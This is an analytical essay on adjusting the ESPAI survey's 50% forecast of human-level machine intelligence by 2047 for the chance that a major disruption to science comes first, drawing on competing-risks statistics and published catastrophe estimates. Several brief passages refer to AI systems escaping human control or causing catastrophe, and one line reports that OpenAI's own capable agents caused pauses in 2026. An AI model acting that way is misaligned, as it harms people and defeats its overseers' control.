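- q, the chance that a major disruption happens before 2047
- R, the chance that HLMI exists by 2047 if a major disruption does happen before then

On the reading of the disruption clause that best fits its wording, the published 50% is G.

Every possible future either has a major disruption before 2047 or doesn't. The chance that HLMI exists and no disruption has happened is G(1 − q), which is the definition of conditional probability rearranged. The chance that HLMI exists and a disruption has happened is Rq. No future belongs to both groups, so the two chances add up:

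F = G(1 − q) + Rq

Statisticians call this the law of total probability. It is true whatever causes the disruptions and however they affect AI.

R is the hardest term to estimate, because the survey answers don't cover disrupted futures. But R must lie between 0 and 1, so F must lie between G(1 − q) and G(1 − q) + q, a range of width q. In the earlier example, with 10 disrupted futures out of 100, the range was 45% to 55%.

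Researchers who work with incomplete data have the same problem. If a tenth of the people in a sample don't report their income, and the researcher assumes nothing about them, the share of the whole sample below some income could be anywhere in a ten-point range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits this approach to the economist Charles Manski's 1989 work. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls the ends of the range "worst case bounds", because they rest on no assumptions and so give the widest range that fits the data. Any assumption about the missing cases narrows the range. Here, the earlier assumption that a disruption doesn't make HLMI more likely by a given date means that R is no larger than G, and F is no larger than the published figure.

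The formula can also be written as

F = G − q(G − R)

In this form, the amount to subtract from the published figure is the chance of a disruption multiplied by how much a disruption would lower the chance of HLMI. If a disruption before 2047 has a 20% chance and would lower the chance of HLMI from 50% to 40%, the correction is two percentage points. If the disruption has a 10% chance but would rule out HLMI altogether, the correction is five points. A reader therefore needs to estimate how much a war would lower the chance of HLMI, as well as how likely a war is.

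### What simple multiplication leaves out

R may be above zero, because HLMI could arrive before the disruption or after science recovered from it. Multiplying the published figure by the chance of no disruption, which gives 45% when q is 10%, treats R as zero.

The product is therefore the lowest value F could take. It is exactly the probability that HLMI exists by 2047 and no major disruption has happened. An investor whose shares would pay off only if HLMI exists and the economy is intact might want that number, but someone asking whether HLMI will exist needs F.

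### Adding up the years

A terminal disruption is one after which HLMI is never built. R is above zero even for a terminal disruption because HLMI may arrive first, so the calculation depends on the order of events.

Medical statisticians routinely deal with such problems, since a patient may die of a heart attack before cancer can kill them. They use the term cumulative incidence for the chance that an event happens by a given date and before any event that would prevent it. Here it is the chance that HLMI arrives by a given date and before any terminal disruption.

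To calculate it, take each year in turn. Multiply the chance that HLMI arrives in that year by the chance that no terminal disruption has happened before it, and add up the results:

F = sum over years of (chance that HLMI arrives in the year) × (chance of no disruption before it)

The chance that HLMI arrives in 2035 is how much the arrival curve rises during that year. A reader with a published arrival curve and a guess about disruptions can do the calculation in a spreadsheet.

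The method requires HLMI and disruption to be independent, meaning that knowing when one would happen doesn't help predict the other. The conditional curve is then also the curve for an imaginary world without disruptions. Hinchliffe and Lambert (2013), in *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions*, make the same point about breast cancer. If causes of death are independent, a curve for cancer deaths alone gives a patient's risk "in a hypothetical world where it is not possible to die from anything else". They think this curve is of little use to patients, who can die of other things, and recommend cumulative incidence for decisions.

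Independence is a strong assumption for AI and war, and data cannot show whether it holds. As *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* explains for patients, once one event happens, we cannot observe when the other would have happened.

### A formula for constant hazards

The yearly sum becomes a short formula if both hazard rates are constant over time. A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Let a be the hazard rate for HLMI's arrival and h the rate for a terminal disruption.

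After s years, the chance that HLMI has not arrived is e^(−as), where e is about 2.718. The chance that no disruption has happened is e^(−hs). Because the two are independent, the chance that neither has happened is the product, e^(−(a+h)s). The chance that HLMI then arrives in the next short interval is a times the length of the interval. Adding up these chances from now until year t, by integration, gives

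F = a/(a + h) × (1 − e^(−(a+h)t))

*Understanding competing risks* (Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues, 2011) recommends a simulation method that shows what each factor means. The method first draws the time of the first event, of either kind, using the total hazard a + h. It then draws which event it was, with chances in proportion to the two hazards. The factor 1 − e^(−(a+h)t) is the chance that an event has happened by year t, and a/(a + h) is the chance that the event was HLMI. Given unlimited time, one of the two events is certain to happen, so a/(a + h) is also the chance that HLMI ever arrives.

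Real hazards are rarely constant, but the formula can still work well. Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2021), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, applied it to 186 types of harmful event in 17 clinical trials and compared the results with those of a standard method that does not assume constant hazards. Assuming constant hazards caused hardly any error, provided the formula included the events that could come first, such as death or an early end to treatment. Without those events, the estimates were on average about twice as high as the standard method's. Clinical trials last only a few years, however, so this is weak support for using the formula over several decades.

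### From a probability to a hazard rate

People usually state a risk over a period, such as a 10% chance of a major war in the next 24 years. If the hazard is constant, the conversion is

hazard = −ln(1 − p) / t

where p is the probability, t is the number of years and ln is the natural logarithm. *Evaluating the health and health economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a protocol for a study of delayed cancer care in Belgium, uses the same equation to convert between probabilities and yearly rates. For a 10% chance over 24 years, the hazard is 0.105 / 24, or 0.44% a year.

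Dividing a 10% chance of disruption over 24 years by 24 gives 0.42% a year, which is close enough for most purposes, but simple division is inaccurate when the probability is large. Dividing a 50% chance by 24 gives 2.08% a year, yet a constant hazard of 2.08% would produce only a 39% chance over the 24 years. The hazard has to be 2.89% to reach 50%, because each year it applies only to the futures where disruption hasn't already happened.

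The same relation in reverse, p = 1 − e^(−ht), shows how a small yearly hazard adds up over a long time. A hazard of 0.5% a year gives a 39% chance over a century, and 1% a year gives 63%.

### The 2047 date as an example

Grace and colleagues collected their answers in October 2023, 24 years before late 2047. A constant hazard of a = 2.89% a year gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving over those 24 years. It also gives 10% by mid-2027 and 20% by mid-2031, which match the published curve, so this single rate reproduces the survey's conditional forecast up to 2047.

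Suppose, for illustration, that terminal disruptions have a hazard of h = 0.5% a year. The chance of a disruption by late 2047 is then q = 11.3%. Adding the 2.89% hazard of HLMI gives a total hazard of 3.39% a year, so the chance that HLMI or a disruption has happened by late 2047 is 55.7%. HLMI comes first in 2.89 / 3.39, or 85.2%, of those cases. Multiplying the two percentages gives F = 47.4%.

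The possible futures in late 2047 fall into four groups:

| | No disruption by 2047 | Disruption by 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI has arrived | 44.3% | 3.1% |
| HLMI has not arrived | 44.3% | 8.2% |

(The figures add up to 99.9% because of rounding.) The unconditional forecast is the sum of the top row, 44.3% + 3.1% = 47.4%. Simple multiplication gives only 44.3% because it leaves out the 3.1% of futures in which HLMI came first and a disruption followed. In the general formula, R is the share of the right-hand column that has HLMI, about 27%.

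R can be estimated roughly without using hazards. The disruptions are spread fairly evenly over the 24 years, so on average they happen about halfway through, around 2035, when the arrival curve is at about 29%. Using 29% for R gives F = 47.7%, close to the exact answer. This estimate is less accurate for long periods and high hazards, because more of the disruptions then come early.

The yearly sum is also close. It is 47.6% if a disruption can stop HLMI only when it happens in an earlier year, and 47.3% if a disruption in the same year always comes first. The formula gives a value between the two because it allows for either order within a year.

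The next table repeats the calculation for other hazards. The last two columns give the number of years from October 2023 until HLMI has a 50% chance of having arrived, and the chance that it ever arrives.

| Disruption hazard per year | Chance of disruption by 2047 | HLMI by 2047, simple product | HLMI by 2047, cumulative incidence | Years to a 50% chance | HLMI ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 24 | 100% |
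| 0.5% | 11.3% | 44.3% | 47.4% | 26.1 | 85% |
| 1% | 21.3% | 39.3% | 45.1% | 28.8 | 74% |
| 2% | 38.1% | 30.9% | 40.8% | 38.3 | 59% |
| 3% | 51.3% | 24.3% | 37.1% | never | 49% |

At h = 0.5%, a reader who takes the 50% forecast for 2047 as unconditional overstates the probability of HLMI by 2.6 points. The error is much smaller than the doubling in the clinical trials because the hazard of disruption here is only about a sixth of the hazard of HLMI. The correction grows with h, but more slowly than with the simple product.

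The 50% date moves faster than the 2047 probability. At h = 0.5% it is about 26 years after the survey, in late 2049, and at h = 1% it is in mid-2052. It keeps getting later as h rises, because the curve levels off at a/(a + h). Once h is as high as a, at 2.89%, the curve never reaches 50%, so there is no median date. HLMI could still be fairly likely by 2047. In the last row of the table, it has a 37% chance of arriving by then and a 49% chance of ever arriving.

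The survey's conditional curve is most misleading about the chance that HLMI ever arrives. The curve approaches 100%, but even a 0.5% hazard of terminal disruption leaves a 15% chance that HLMI never arrives.

For dates close to the survey, the disruption clause makes little difference. At h = 0.5%, the 10% figure for 2027 falls to 9.9% and the 20% figure for 2031 to 19.6%. A company planning for the next five years can ignore the clause unless it expects a much higher risk of disruption than any in the table.

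The constant hazard is too high for dates after 2047. It would give HLMI an 80% chance by 2079, but the published curve doesn't reach 80% until 2110. To match that, the hazard must average about 1.45% a year between 2047 and 2110. If it dropped straight to that value in late 2047, the 50% date at h = 0.5% would be about 28 years after the survey instead of 26. At h = 1% it would be nearly 34 years instead of 29. The published curve probably flattens more gradually, so the true values should lie in between. The 2047 probabilities in the table don't change, because they depend only on the curve up to that date.

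The flatter curve considerably affects the estimate for 2110. With the lower arrival hazard after 2047 and h = 0.5%, the chance of HLMI by 2110 is about 71%, compared with the published 80%. Multiplying the published figure by the chance of no disruption through 2110 would give 52%. Both the correction and the error from multiplying grow with the length of the period.

### If the clause means "none before HLMI arrives"

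The calculations so far assume that respondents took the clause to mean no disruption before 2047. If they took it to mean no disruption before HLMI arrives, the same beliefs produce a different answer.

Consider a respondent who believes that a is 2.89% and h is 0.5%. If the question assumes no disruption before 2047, she should give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by then. If it assumes no disruption before HLMI, she should count only the futures in which HLMI arrives before any disruption, which are 85.2% of the total. In 47.4% of all futures, HLMI does so by 2047, so her answer should be 47.4 / 85.2, or about 56%.

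Her answer rises because this condition removes a larger share of the late arrivals than of the early ones. At h = 1%, her answer would be about 61%.

*Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this point with an imaginary forecaster called Alice. Leaving other catastrophes aside, Alice thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years. She is certain that, without AGI, a nuclear war would cause extinction in the same century, again with equal probability at any time. If the question is about a world without nuclear war, her median date for AGI is 50 years away.

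If the condition is that no war comes before AGI, Alice's median is much earlier, at 29 years, because the chance that AGI arrives at a given moment and before the war shrinks steadily over the century. The post gives the median as 33 years, but that is the average. Her unconditional median is 100 years, because she gives AGI only a 50% chance of coming before the war and reaches that 50% only at the end of the century. The same beliefs therefore lead to medians of 29, 50 and 100 years, depending on the condition.

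Converting the ESPAI figure means working backwards, with a different calculation for each reading of the clause. If respondents meant "none before HLMI arrives" when they gave 50% for 2047, the factor 1 − e^(−(a+h)t) must equal 50%, so the 2.89% is the total hazard a + h. With h at 0.5%, the hazard for HLMI alone is 2.39%. The chance that HLMI ever arrives is then 2.39 / 2.89, or 82.7%, and the unconditional chance of HLMI by 2047 is 50% × 82.7% = 41.3%.

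Multiplication is correct here because the multiplier is the chance that HLMI ever arrives before a disruption. Under this reading, the 50% already includes futures in which a disruption follows HLMI, so the product leaves nothing out.

If respondents assumed that disruption never happens, the conversion is the same as for "none before 2047", as long as HLMI and disruption are independent. With a constant hazard, the probability that disruption never happens is zero, so "never" has to mean not within some very long period, such as the next thousand years.

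| Condition | Answer for 2047 if a = 2.89% and h = 0.5% | Unconditional chance by 2047 if the answer was 50% and h = 0.5% | 50% date, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption before 2047 | 50% | 47.4% | Late 2049 |
| No disruption ever | 50% | 47.4% | Late 2049 |
| No disruption before HLMI arrives | 55.7% | 41.3% | Late 2055 |
| None | 47.4% | 50% | Late 2047 |

At h = 0.5%, the two readings give unconditional figures six points apart, more than twice the correction for disruption under the reading that best fits the wording. At h = 1%, the two figures are 45.1% and 32.7%. Using the wrong conversion can therefore give a badly wrong answer even after h is settled. The figures for "none before HLMI arrives" are also less certain, because the chance that HLMI ever comes first depends on the part of the arrival curve after 2047.

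### Disruptions that only delay HLMI

Many disruptions would set research back without ending it, and statisticians use a different kind of model for such setbacks. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients*, a study of bone fractures, describes an "illness-death model", in which a patient can pass through a temporary state of illness before reaching a final state. For HLMI, the temporary state is disrupted science and the final state is the arrival of HLMI. In a terminal disruption, science never leaves the disrupted state.

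In the simplest version, a disruption stops research for ten years, and research then resumes where it left off. Suppose this can happen once, with the same hazard of 0.5% a year. The delay pushes HLMI past 2047 only if HLMI was due between late 2037 and late 2047 and a disruption struck before then. If HLMI was due earlier, it would still arrive in time with ten years added. The chance that HLMI was due in that decade is 16.7%, and a disruption strikes first in about 9% of those futures. The delay therefore pushes HLMI past 2047 in about 1.5% of all futures, so the unconditional chance of HLMI by 2047 is 48.5%.

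With the same hazard, a terminal disruption, which ends research permanently, gave 47.4% for 2047, only about one point below the figure for a ten-year delay. A five-year delay would give 49.2% and a twenty-year delay 47.5%. A delay of 24 years or more has the same effect on the 2047 figure as a terminal disruption.

The difference between ten-year delays and terminal disruptions is much clearer at later dates. With ten-year delays, HLMI eventually arrives in every future, and the 50% date is about a year later, in late 2048. With terminal disruptions, the 50% date is two years later, and HLMI never arrives in 15% of futures.

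Research might also continue at a slower pace. If a disruption permanently halved the hazard for HLMI, from 2.89% to 1.44% a year, the chance of HLMI by 2047 would be 48.9%. A ten-year halt would lower the chance by 2047 slightly more.

A reader who expects both terminal and delaying disruptions can take a weighted average of the two results, as long as only the first disruption matters. If four in ten disruptions are terminal and the other six cause a ten-year delay, the chance of HLMI by 2047 is 0.4 × 47.4% + 0.6 × 48.5%, or 48.1%, and the chance that HLMI ever arrives is 94%.

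Because the disruption clause excludes only major setbacks, a worse possible disruption can make the conditional forecast earlier. A commenter on the LessWrong post gives the example of someone who expects humans to reach another planet in 50 years if all goes well, but who sees some risk of an economic disaster or pandemic before then. The worse the possible disaster, the later the expected date, until the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. The condition then excludes it from the forecast, and the date suddenly becomes earlier.

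The word "major" has the same effect in the HLMI question. A respondent who regards a ten-year halt as an ordinary setback should include it in her forecast and answer 48.5% for 2047. If the halt lasted twenty years, she might still call it ordinary and answer 47.5%. If she decides it is major, her answer should return to 50%, even though she has the same event in mind.

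## Choosing the disruption probability

Converting the 2047 forecast requires an estimate of how likely a major disruption is. Researchers have published many estimates of the chance of human extinction, global catastrophe and harm from AI, but few cover the right events. A suitable estimate includes everything that would seriously disrupt science, however many people survive. It excludes disasters that only HLMI could cause, because they would happen too late to prevent HLMI from arriving.

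### Extinction and catastrophe

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Ord, a philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. A nuclear war that stopped research for thirty years would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt, although it could easily push HLMI past 2047.

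In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other risks. It had separate questions about extinction and about catastrophe, meaning an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 9% and the chance of extinction at 1%. The median expert put them at 20% and 6%.

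The gap is especially wide for nuclear war. Superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance and extinction through nuclear war less than 0.1%. Using the extinction figure would leave out nearly all the probability they gave to nuclear wars that kill hundreds of millions of people.

The catastrophe figures are also too low for this purpose. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, so it would not count as a catastrophe. An invasion of Taiwan that cut off the supply of advanced chips but killed relatively few people would not count either. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated how likely a pandemic was to delay AI, they adjusted for this by multiplying Ord's figure for extinction-level pandemics by ten and treating a tournament's catastrophe estimate as a lower bound.

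They also estimated the chances of smaller events, at 40% for a war by 2043 and 0.5% a year for a severe depression. The table converts all these figures to yearly hazards and applies them to the 50% forecast for 2047. The last column assumes that every such event would be a terminal disruption and that its timing is independent of AI progress.

| Event | Published estimate | Hazard per year | Chance by late 2047 | HLMI by 2047 |
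|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (superforecasters) | 1% by 2100 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 49.9% |
| Catastrophe (superforecasters) | 9% by 2100 | 0.12% | 2.9% | 49.4% |
| Existential catastrophe (Ord) | 1 in 6 in a century | 0.18% | 4.3% | 49.0% |
| Catastrophe (experts) | 20% by 2100 | 0.29% | 6.6% | 48.5% |
| Severe depression | 0.5% a year | 0.5% | 11.3% | 47.4% |
| War | 40% by 2043 | 2.6% | 46% | 38.7% |

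The extinction and catastrophe estimates lower the forecast by at most 1.5 points, even though they come from people who disagree widely about how dangerous the century will be. The war estimate lowers it by more than 11 points. The choice of events to count therefore matters more than the choice between Ord, the superforecasters and the experts. The war row overstates the effect, because most wars would delay HLMI rather than prevent it, and a 40% chance of a serious enough war by 2043 is pessimistic.

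### Harm from AI itself

Ord's 1 in 6 includes a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from AI that does not share human values. Most of that risk presumably comes from systems at least as capable as HLMI, so the disaster would follow HLMI's arrival. Using the full 1 in 6 would therefore lower the chance that HLMI is ever built because of what HLMI might do afterwards. Without AI, Ord's total is about 7% for the century, and the chance of a disruption by late 2047 falls from 4.3% to just under 2%. The same correction to the superforecasters' 9% is smaller because they put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at only 2.1%.

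Removing all the AI risk makes the disruption probability slightly too low, because it should include catastrophes caused by AI weaker than HLMI. Neither Ord's figure nor the tournament's shows how much of the risk comes before HLMI.

The ESPAI's own questions about disaster look like a convenient source because the same survey produced the 2047 date. One begins "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist" and asks how good or bad its long-run impact on humanity will be. Grace and colleagues report a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9% for extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

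Neither number can be used as the disruption probability. The respondents were told to assume HLMI arrives, so their answers concern what happens after that. The question also sets no deadline and doesn't cover a war or pandemic unconnected to HLMI. The 9% can be used to calculate the probability that HLMI arrives and turns out extremely badly. If terminal disruptions have a hazard of 0.5% a year, HLMI has an 85% chance of ever arriving, so the combined probability is 0.85 × 9%, or about 8%.

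In three other ESPAI questions, respondents estimated the probability of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, without assuming HLMI. The median was 5% for a disaster caused by future AI advances, 10% for one caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and 5% for one caused by future AI advances within 100 years. These answers could include a disaster caused by weaker AI, so they come closer to what the formula needs. But respondents did not say whether they expected the disaster before or after HLMI, and the wording leaves out any disaster from which people would recover.

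### When AI progress and disruption are linked

The formulas for constant hazards assume that the timing of a disruption is independent of the timing of HLMI, but the two may be linked. Faster AI progress could make a catastrophe more likely by putting dangerous tools in more hands, or it could alarm governments into banning large training runs. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a small example, since the company's own capable agents caused them. Competition over AI could also lead to a war that destroys the chip factories AI depends on.

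Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that a world on course for advanced AI faces a higher risk of disruption from regulation, war and engineered pandemics than it otherwise would, and a lower risk from natural pandemics.

War could also speed AI up. In Hadshar's summary of the tournament forecasters' reasoning, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, some teams expected wars to start an AI arms race and bring advanced AI sooner, while others expected wars to slow development. If the first group is right about some wars, HLMI by 2047 could be more likely in a future with a war than in a peaceful one, and the correction for those futures would be upward.

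Fast progress may also reduce some risks. One critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that a severe depression seems less likely in a world where AI is doing a fifth of all work and attracting huge investment. If so, the historical rate of depressions would overstate the risk in futures where HLMI is close.

### Learning that nothing happened, or supposing it

If you learn that a friend finished a long drive without an accident, you have slight evidence that she drove slowly. But if you are only supposing that she has no accident, to estimate when she would arrive, you have no reason to change your guess about her speed.

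The same distinction applies to HLMI when fast progress is also risky. For example, a respondent might think two scenarios are equally likely. In the fast and risky one, HLMI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2047 if nothing interrupts research, and a terminal disruption has a 40% chance of happening by then. In the slow and safe one, the chances are 20% and 10%. Within each scenario, the two events are independent.

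Of 100 futures, 50 are fast and 50 are slow. Disruptions occur in 20 of the fast futures and 5 of the slow ones, which leaves 30 fast and 45 slow futures without a disruption. Someone who learned in 2047 that no disruption had happened should therefore lower the probability of the fast scenario from 50% to 40%. HLMI exists in 24 of the 30 fast futures and 9 of the 45 slow ones, so its probability given no disruption is 33 out of 75, or 44%.

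If we instead remove the disruptions from every future, the answer changes. All 50 fast futures and all 50 slow ones remain, and HLMI arrives in 40 of the fast ones and 10 of the slow ones, so its probability is 50%.

| | Fast and risky | Slow and safe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 50% | 50% | |
| Chance of disruption by 2047 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Probability of the scenario after learning of no disruption | 40% | 60% | |
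| HLMI by 2047, disruptions supposed away | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| HLMI by 2047, after learning of no disruption | 80% | 20% | 44% |
| HLMI by 2047, unconditional | 66.8% | 19.0% | 42.9% |

The ESPAI clause reads most naturally as a supposition. Respondents had to "assume" that science continues, and few people would conclude from that instruction that AI must be progressing more slowly than they had thought. But the usual notation for a conditional probability, P(A | N), corresponds to the other reading, in which the lack of a disruption counts as evidence, so a respondent with training in probability might well answer 44%.

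The right conversion depends on which answer the respondent gave. If they supposed a world without disruptions, the reliable method is to convert each scenario separately and then average the results. With constant hazards, the fast scenario gives 66.8% and the slow one 19.0%, so the unconditional forecast is 42.9%. A reader who saw only the 50% answer and the overall 25% chance of disruption would get 44.2% from the constant-hazard formula. That is only 1.3 points too high, because the formula takes a forecast for a hypothetical world without disruptions, which is what the 50% answer is.

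For someone who answered 44%, the law of total probability is exact. It adds 44% × 75%, for the futures without a disruption, to the probability of a disrupted future in which HLMI came first. HLMI comes first in about 10 of the 25 disrupted futures, nearly all of them fast ones, so the total is again 43%. Applying the constant-hazard formula to the 44% answer would give 38.8%, about four points too low, because the respondent had already lowered that answer to account for the same risk.

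The gap between the two readings shrinks as the link between speed and risk weakens. If both scenarios had the same chance of disruption, learning that none had happened would not change the respondent's probability for either scenario, and both methods would give 50%. If slow progress were riskier, learning that no disruption had happened would make her think the fast scenario more likely, and her answer would rise above 50%.

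### A published conversion

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 forecast is one of the few published that state their disruption factors separately. The forecast, which they entered in a contest on AI held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the probability of transformative AGI by 2043. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour. Each probability in the table is conditional on the steps above it.

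| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delay that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
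| No derailment by pandemic | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The first five steps multiply to about 1.1%, which is the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 if nothing derails it. The last five multiply to about 38%, so a world otherwise on course for it has about a 62% chance of being derailed.

The war factor combines a 40% chance of war with a 75% chance that the war would delay transformative AGI past 2043. The product is 30%, which leaves 70%, so multiplying by this factor doesn't treat every disruption as fatal to AI. In the general formula, F = G − q(G − R), the chance of disruption q is 40% and R is a quarter of G, so F is 70% of G. Each derailment factor is therefore the ratio of the forecast with the risk to the forecast without it. The chance of a depression over 20 years is about 10%, and the 95% factor implies that about half of depressions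 would cause a long enough delay.

Critics objected that multiplying many probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely, because people forget alternative routes to the result and don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that a product of ten probabilities will almost always be low, but argue that their steps are general enough to allow for different routes and that each estimate assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, they think chip production would grow much faster if the right algorithms already existed.

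Their war estimate is harder to defend. Much of it rests on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but the fifth step already assumes massive growth in chip production. Many of the new factories would probably be outside Taiwan, so an invasion would do less damage. They have since conceded that the estimate may be too high for this reason.

A similar objection applies to regulation. Strict rules would slow research on algorithms and chips, so if the first five steps have succeeded, there were probably no strict rules. The critic who raised the Taiwan and regulation objections added that if those steps have only a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, they would probably succeed just before the deadline, leaving hardly any time for a war to disrupt them.

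The objections about regulation and timing treat the success of the first five steps as something we have learned. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they were only supposing it. They said the first five steps give the chance of transformative AGI in a world without derailments, and the last five give the chance that no derailment stops a world that would otherwise get there. Under that interpretation, a pandemic in 2025 can derail an AI system that would have arrived in 2042, and the multiplication is valid. The critic doubted that they had kept to this interpretation, because some of their reasons for expecting derailment, such as AI-designed pandemics, assume that very capable AI already exists.

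The list of factors is also one-sided, since it includes depressions but not booms. The same critic proposed adding events that could put a world back on course: an international AI race, an expensive superhuman AI that makes scientific breakthroughs, or an economic boom that increases investment in the field. Giving each event a 5% chance raises the forecast from 0.4% to about 14%, and even a 1% chance for each raises it to about 3%. This omission matters much less for the ESPAI forecast, because the disruption clause excludes only negative disruptions, so respondents have already allowed for booms and breakthroughs.

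Applying Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's factors directly to the ESPAI date would be a mistake. Respondents who read the clause in the way that best fits its wording already allowed for regulation in their 50% for 2047, so the regulation factor would count it twice. Multiplying the 50% by all five derailment factors gives 19%, while using only the factors for war, pandemic and depression gives 30%.

That is still too low, because each factor depends on the forecast it was made for. Someone who thinks transformative AGI would barely arrive by 2043 should expect even a short delay to push it past the deadline. The ESPAI curve gives HLMI a 44% chance by late 2043, with much of that probability coming earlier. If a war had a 40% chance over those 20 years and always ended AI research for good, HLMI's chance would fall to 35%, or 0.80 times the original. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's factor is lower, at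 0.70, even though they assumed that a quarter of wars would not cause a long enough delay. Another forecast can therefore use their 40% chance of war but not their 0.70 factor.

### One group's dates and another group's risks

Most readers will have to take the date from one group, such as AI researchers, and the disruption probability from another, such as superforecasters. The two groups disagree about AI, and their views of AI affect their views of risk. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. They could take AGI to mean cheap AI able to replace human labor fully. The ESPAI curve passes 50% before 2050.

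The superforecasters' estimate of a 9% chance of catastrophe therefore describes a century in which very capable AI probably arrives late or not at all. When asked to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. If they believed the researchers' dates, they would probably also raise their estimate of the risk of an AI-assisted attack or a war over AI before HLMI. Combining the researchers' 50% with the superforecasters' 9% produces a forecast that neither group holds, and it probably makes the correction too small.

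Taking both numbers from the tournament doesn't solve the problem. The superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The system only had to pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests, which is much easier than HLMI. The question has no disruption clause in Hadshar's reprint, and the forecasters' arguments for later dates included wars, economic downturns, deliberate slowdowns and a catastrophe from some other cause. Their dates are already unconditional, so subtracting their 9% would count the same disasters twice.

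Even a single group's answers may be inconsistent. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100.

Averaging can also hide a link within a group between how soon people expect HLMI and how likely they think disruption is. Suppose the two scenarios in the earlier example are the views of two respondents. One expects HLMI soon and sees a 40% chance of disruption, and the other expects it late and sees a 10% chance. Converting each person's forecast and then averaging gives 42.9%, while converting the average forecast with the average risk gives 44.2%. The published ESPAI results allow only the second method, because the survey did not collect each person's probability of disruption. If researchers who expect HLMI early also tend to expect more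 disruption, this method will slightly overestimate the chance of HLMI by 2047.

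## Do respondents apply the condition?

The conversions in the last two sections assume that respondents followed the disruption clause. If they ignored it and allowed for wars and depressions as they normally would, the 50% for 2047 is already an unconditional forecast, and a reader who lowers it counts the same disasters twice. People might also leave disasters out of long-range forecasts even when nobody asks them to. In that case, forecasts from surveys without a clause are conditional too and need lowering as well.

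A date alone doesn't show what a respondent assumed. The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison of two ESPAI questions that describe almost the same event.

### HLMI against full automation of labor

The HLMI question has the disruption clause, but the FAOL question does not. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of the two questions, so the groups should have held similar views on average, and a large difference between their dates must come from the questions.

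In all four surveys, the date when machines could do every task and the date when they could do every occupation are decades apart. The dates should be close, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. In the table, the dates for 2024 come from Portfolio and the others from Grace and colleagues. The last column gives the hazard of terminal disruption that would account for the whole gap.

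| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years | Hazard needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 1.5% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 2.9% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 3.8% |

In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues wrote that the gap could "conceivably" come from respondents who expected a major disruption to science. The journal version mentions the missing clause but no longer spells out that explanation.

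The survey team also offers several explanations unrelated to disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to date the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will naturally put full automation even later. The HLMI group did not do this exercise. The team also suspected, from test interviews, that people think of physical work when they hear "occupations" but not when they hear "tasks", or that they take FAOL to mean employers have actually adopted the machines.

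The question told respondents to think of feasibility, so the adoption reading is a mistake, but an easy one to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, says the FAOL date requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". If analysts who study these surveys can read the question that way, a researcher filling in a 15-minute form can too.

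### How much disruption the gap would require

Suppose again that the clause was the only difference between the two groups. If HLMI's hazard is 2.89% a year, as before, then under the constant-hazard formula the hazard of terminal disruption must be about 2.86% a year to delay the 50% date from 24 years to 93. The FAOL group would have had to expect a 93% chance that something permanently ends the research within those 93 years.

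The two hazards must be nearly equal for the unconditional curve to level off barely above 50% and cross 50% as late as 2116. The other surveys give the same pattern, so the last column of the table rises as the forecast date for HLMI gets closer. Researchers' fear of a permanent end to science would have had to more than double between 2016 and 2024, in step with their optimism about AI. Someone who sees AI itself as the main danger could hold this view, but it is unlikely to be the average view of a whole field.

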